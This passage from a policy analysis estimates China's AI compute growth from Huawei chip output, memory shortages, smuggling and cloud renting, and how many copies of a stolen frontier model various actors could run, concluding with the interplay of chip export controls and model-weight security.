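Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's own memory makers, mainly CXMT, would then have to fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM could grow about eightfold by 2028, to around 1 million H100-equivalents. That would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's output is also growing quickly.

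Even the figure for 2026 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Either Chinese factories make more HBM than outsiders can see, or Huawei is getting it somewhere else.

Prices also point to a shortage. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in two months, largely because of the cost of memory. Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for the Ascend 950DT, its version with HBM. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At $37,000, the B300 offers about six times as much, so an acquirer limited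 to Chinese chips gets much less compute for the same budget.

Making the processors is hard too. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can therefore fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030.

SMIC's yields are also low. Defects land more or less at random, so the share of working chips falls exponentially as chips get larger. Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work. By the same arithmetic, the yield would be 18% at 665 square millimetres, the approximate size of the pieces of silicon in Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 35% at 400, the size of those in its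 successor. Huawei probably made them smaller to raise the yield.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. Memory production may also grow fast. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Its output would have to roughly double every year to reach that level from 880,000.

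### Imports, smuggling and renting

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and has refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). It later licensed sales of one fairly strong chip, Nvidia's H200, but in May 2026 Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reported that disputes over customs and over American demands to monitor the chips' use were blocking deliveries. Chinese authorities were also advising companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

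A change in policy on either side could affect China's compute more than several years of domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these exports would provide more than three times as much compute as Huawei's output for the year.

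CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's newer estimate is somewhat higher but overlaps with it. Trade records offer some support for large flows, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors keep bringing new cases, but export controls rely heavily on companies checking their own customers (Fortune, 2026).

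Renting is the largest unknown. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally let Chinese companies use chips in foreign data centers, subject to sanctions checks and restrictions on use. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than four times China's own stock. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

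A thief would hesitate to run a stolen American model on chips rented from an American company. But renting could still help, because a Chinese company that moved its ordinary work to rented chips would free more of its own chips for the stolen model.

### Electricity and construction in China

Electricity is probably a smaller problem for China than for the United States. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say China leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. In TechRadar's *They can build a hospital in a weekend*, Huang also says fast construction and abundant power are China's great advantages, though he has an interest in persuading Washington that withholding his chips won't hold China back.

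The power needed is modest for a large country. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's chips for 2026 drew 700 watts, the rating of its best 2025 model, they would need about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says a whole data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, which would bring the total to about 2 gigawatts.

Huawei's own data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one indication of how fast China is building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies largely on satellite images, estimates that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Horinger's buildings have each taken about two years from shell to full operation. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, growth of about 1.45-fold a year. This is only one site, and an unconfirmed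 plan would expand it to as many as 50 buildings, but the projection does not suggest that China is building at the global pace.

### A range for China's growth

These estimates allow a rough projection, starting from China's 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute that China produces, so total domestic output in 2026 is about 1.1 million. The table shows three cases for later years, ignoring smuggling, renting and the retirement of old chips.

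| Assumption | Stock at end of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Average yearly growth, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output stays at 1.1 million a year | 3.1 million | 5.3 million | 7.5 million | 1.3-fold |
| The same, plus 3 million H200s imported in 2026 | 6.1 million | 8.3 million | 10.5 million | 1.4-fold |
| Domestic output doubles every year | 3.1 million | 9.7 million | 36 million | 1.8-fold |

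The flat-output case is plausible until 2028, because Huawei first has to replace the foreign memory it has used up. After that, output growth depends on how well Chinese memory makers do. Smuggling another 300,000 H100-equivalents a year would raise growth in 2026 from about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold. The 1.5-fold rate used in earlier examples is therefore a reasonable guess for China, though it could be off by several tenths either way. At that rate, China's share of world compute would fall from about 10% to about 6% in 2026.

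The import case also resembles a theft of weights. A single shipment triples China's compute in one year but hardly changes its average growth rate through 2030.

The compute of one company or government project could grow much faster than the country's. If a laboratory with 10% of China's compute got control of 40%, about DeepCent's share in *AI 2027*, its compute would rise fourfold without any new chips. But the laboratory could do this only once, and other Chinese companies would have to give up the chips.

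### What it takes to run a stolen model

To run a model, an acquirer needs enough chip memory to hold the model's weights. Developers don't publish the size of their best closed models, but V4, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has up to 1 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, 1 trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, which would need seven Huawei 950DT chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory needed but make the model somewhat less accurate.

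The model also needs working memory for each conversation or task it is handling. If the acquirer spreads the weights over 16 chips, about 1,300 gigabytes are left for working memory, enough for 100 tasks at 13 gigabytes each. All 100 tasks share the same weights, so the 16 chips can run 100 copies of the AI researcher at once.

Their speed depends on how quickly the chips can read the weights. V4 uses only about 37 billion weights for each token, but 100 different tasks will together need most of the model. Each 950DT reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so 16 of them can read the whole model 64 times a second. Each reading produces one token for every task, or 6,400 tokens a second. The chips can do enough arithmetic for about 216,000 tokens a second, so memory speed is by far the tighter limit. Real systems fall well short of both figures.

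Running a model usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, which suits Chinese chips fairly well. Huawei's 950DT reads memory about as fast as an H100, though it does half the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that, measured by memory speed, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, instead of 1%. China would therefore be at less of a disadvantage in running a stolen model than in training a new one. This does not hold when the model reads long documents or large amounts of code, because that takes much more arithmetic for each byte read from memory.

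Above the minimum, the number of copies rises in proportion to the number of chips. The table uses the same assumptions for actors of different sizes.

| Chips | Groups of 16 | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 6,250,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 625,000 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 6,200 |
| 16 | 1 | 100 |

An acquirer with a tenth of the developer's chips can run about a tenth as many copies, though it could run fewer if its software is worse. Tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, found that one program for running models produced almost five times as many tokens as another on identical Nvidia hardware. Weights don't include such software, but anyone can download good open versions for Nvidia chips. The developer also has to use many of its chips to serve customers, while the acquirer could use nearly all of its chips for research.

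### Smaller states, companies and criminal groups

A criminal group needs very little compute, so growth in its compute hardly matters. Sixteen 950DTs cost about $600,000 at Huawei's asking price and run 100 copies of the model, enough for fraud or hacking. The theft gives such a group an almost purely one-time gain, which lasts until an open model is just as good.

A company in a country with normal access to the chip market can rent chips, so its compute can grow as fast as its budget. It can easily triple its compute every year from a small base, and if it does, it could soon train a model as good as a stolen one. It also has more to lose than a government if someone discovers the theft.

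A smaller state's compute growth depends mainly on whether it can import chips. A state on good terms with Washington can buy or rent them until it runs short of money or electricity. Russia and Iran, which American controls also target, cannot make modern AI chips and rely on smuggling them or renting them from abroad. Their compute probably grows slowly and irregularly. For many years, a stolen model would be better than anything they could train, but they could run relatively few copies of it.

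### Chip controls and weight security

The Cipher Brief's piece on unreleased models argues that American investment and chip export controls could maintain or widen the country's lead, but only if developers can keep their models from being stolen. The earlier calculations support this in one respect, because stolen weights stay useful longest to an acquirer whose compute grows slowly. More effective controls therefore increase what an acquirer can gain from theft, which makes weight security more important.

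Chip controls also limit the damage if weights are stolen, but how much depends on what the acquirer wants to do. A hacking campaign with 600 copies would need about 100 chips on the assumptions above, and no export control is likely to keep 100 chips out of a country that may have smuggled in several hundred thousand. A million automated researchers would need 160,000 chips, plus more for their experiments. The 160,000 chips would be 4% of China's compute at the end of 2025, or nearly 20% if the acquirer's software were five times less efficient. Chip controls can restrict theft-aided research on that scale, but only weight security can prevent misuse by a few hundred copies.

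The main objection to the controls is that scarcity pushes China to make its own chips and use them better. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that models designed to need little compute are spreading, and that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. DeepSeek designed V4 for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access. Epoch AI describes how this could become a cycle in which Chinese laboratories find faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that domestic companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, though he has an interest in saying so.

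IFP, an American think tank that favors strict export controls, replies that Huawei can't make chips at scale because separate controls keep advanced manufacturing equipment out of China. It adds that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips no matter which US chips Washington allowed China to buy. The dispute over H200 deliveries supports the second point, since Chinese authorities steered companies toward domestic chips even after Washington had issued licenses.

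Huawei's recent growth doesn't settle how fast an acquirer's compute can grow. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow only 1.6-fold, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, and higher prices account for part of that. Analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to supply nearly all of China's market, but a country that stops importing chips would reach a high domestic share even if its factories made no more than before.

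It is also unclear how well the chips handle the largest training runs. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips and had to go back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, now claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

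More efficient methods help an acquirer run more copies of a stolen model on each chip. But published methods do little to narrow the gap in compute between countries, because American developers can use them too.

The table of projections roughly shows when the objection could matter. The assumptions most favorable to the critics are that the controls are the only reason Chinese output doubles every year, and that without them it would stay flat while China imported 3 million H200s annually. On those assumptions, China's stock at the end of 2028 would be 9.7 million H100-equivalents with controls and 14.3 million without. The two would be about equal at the end of 2029, and by the end of 2030 China would have 36 million with controls and 22.5 million without. If imports grew over time, or if Beijing would have built up its chip industry anyway, the crossover would come later or never. Even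 in the critics' best case, the controls would leave an acquirer that steals a model in 2027 with less compute for about two years.
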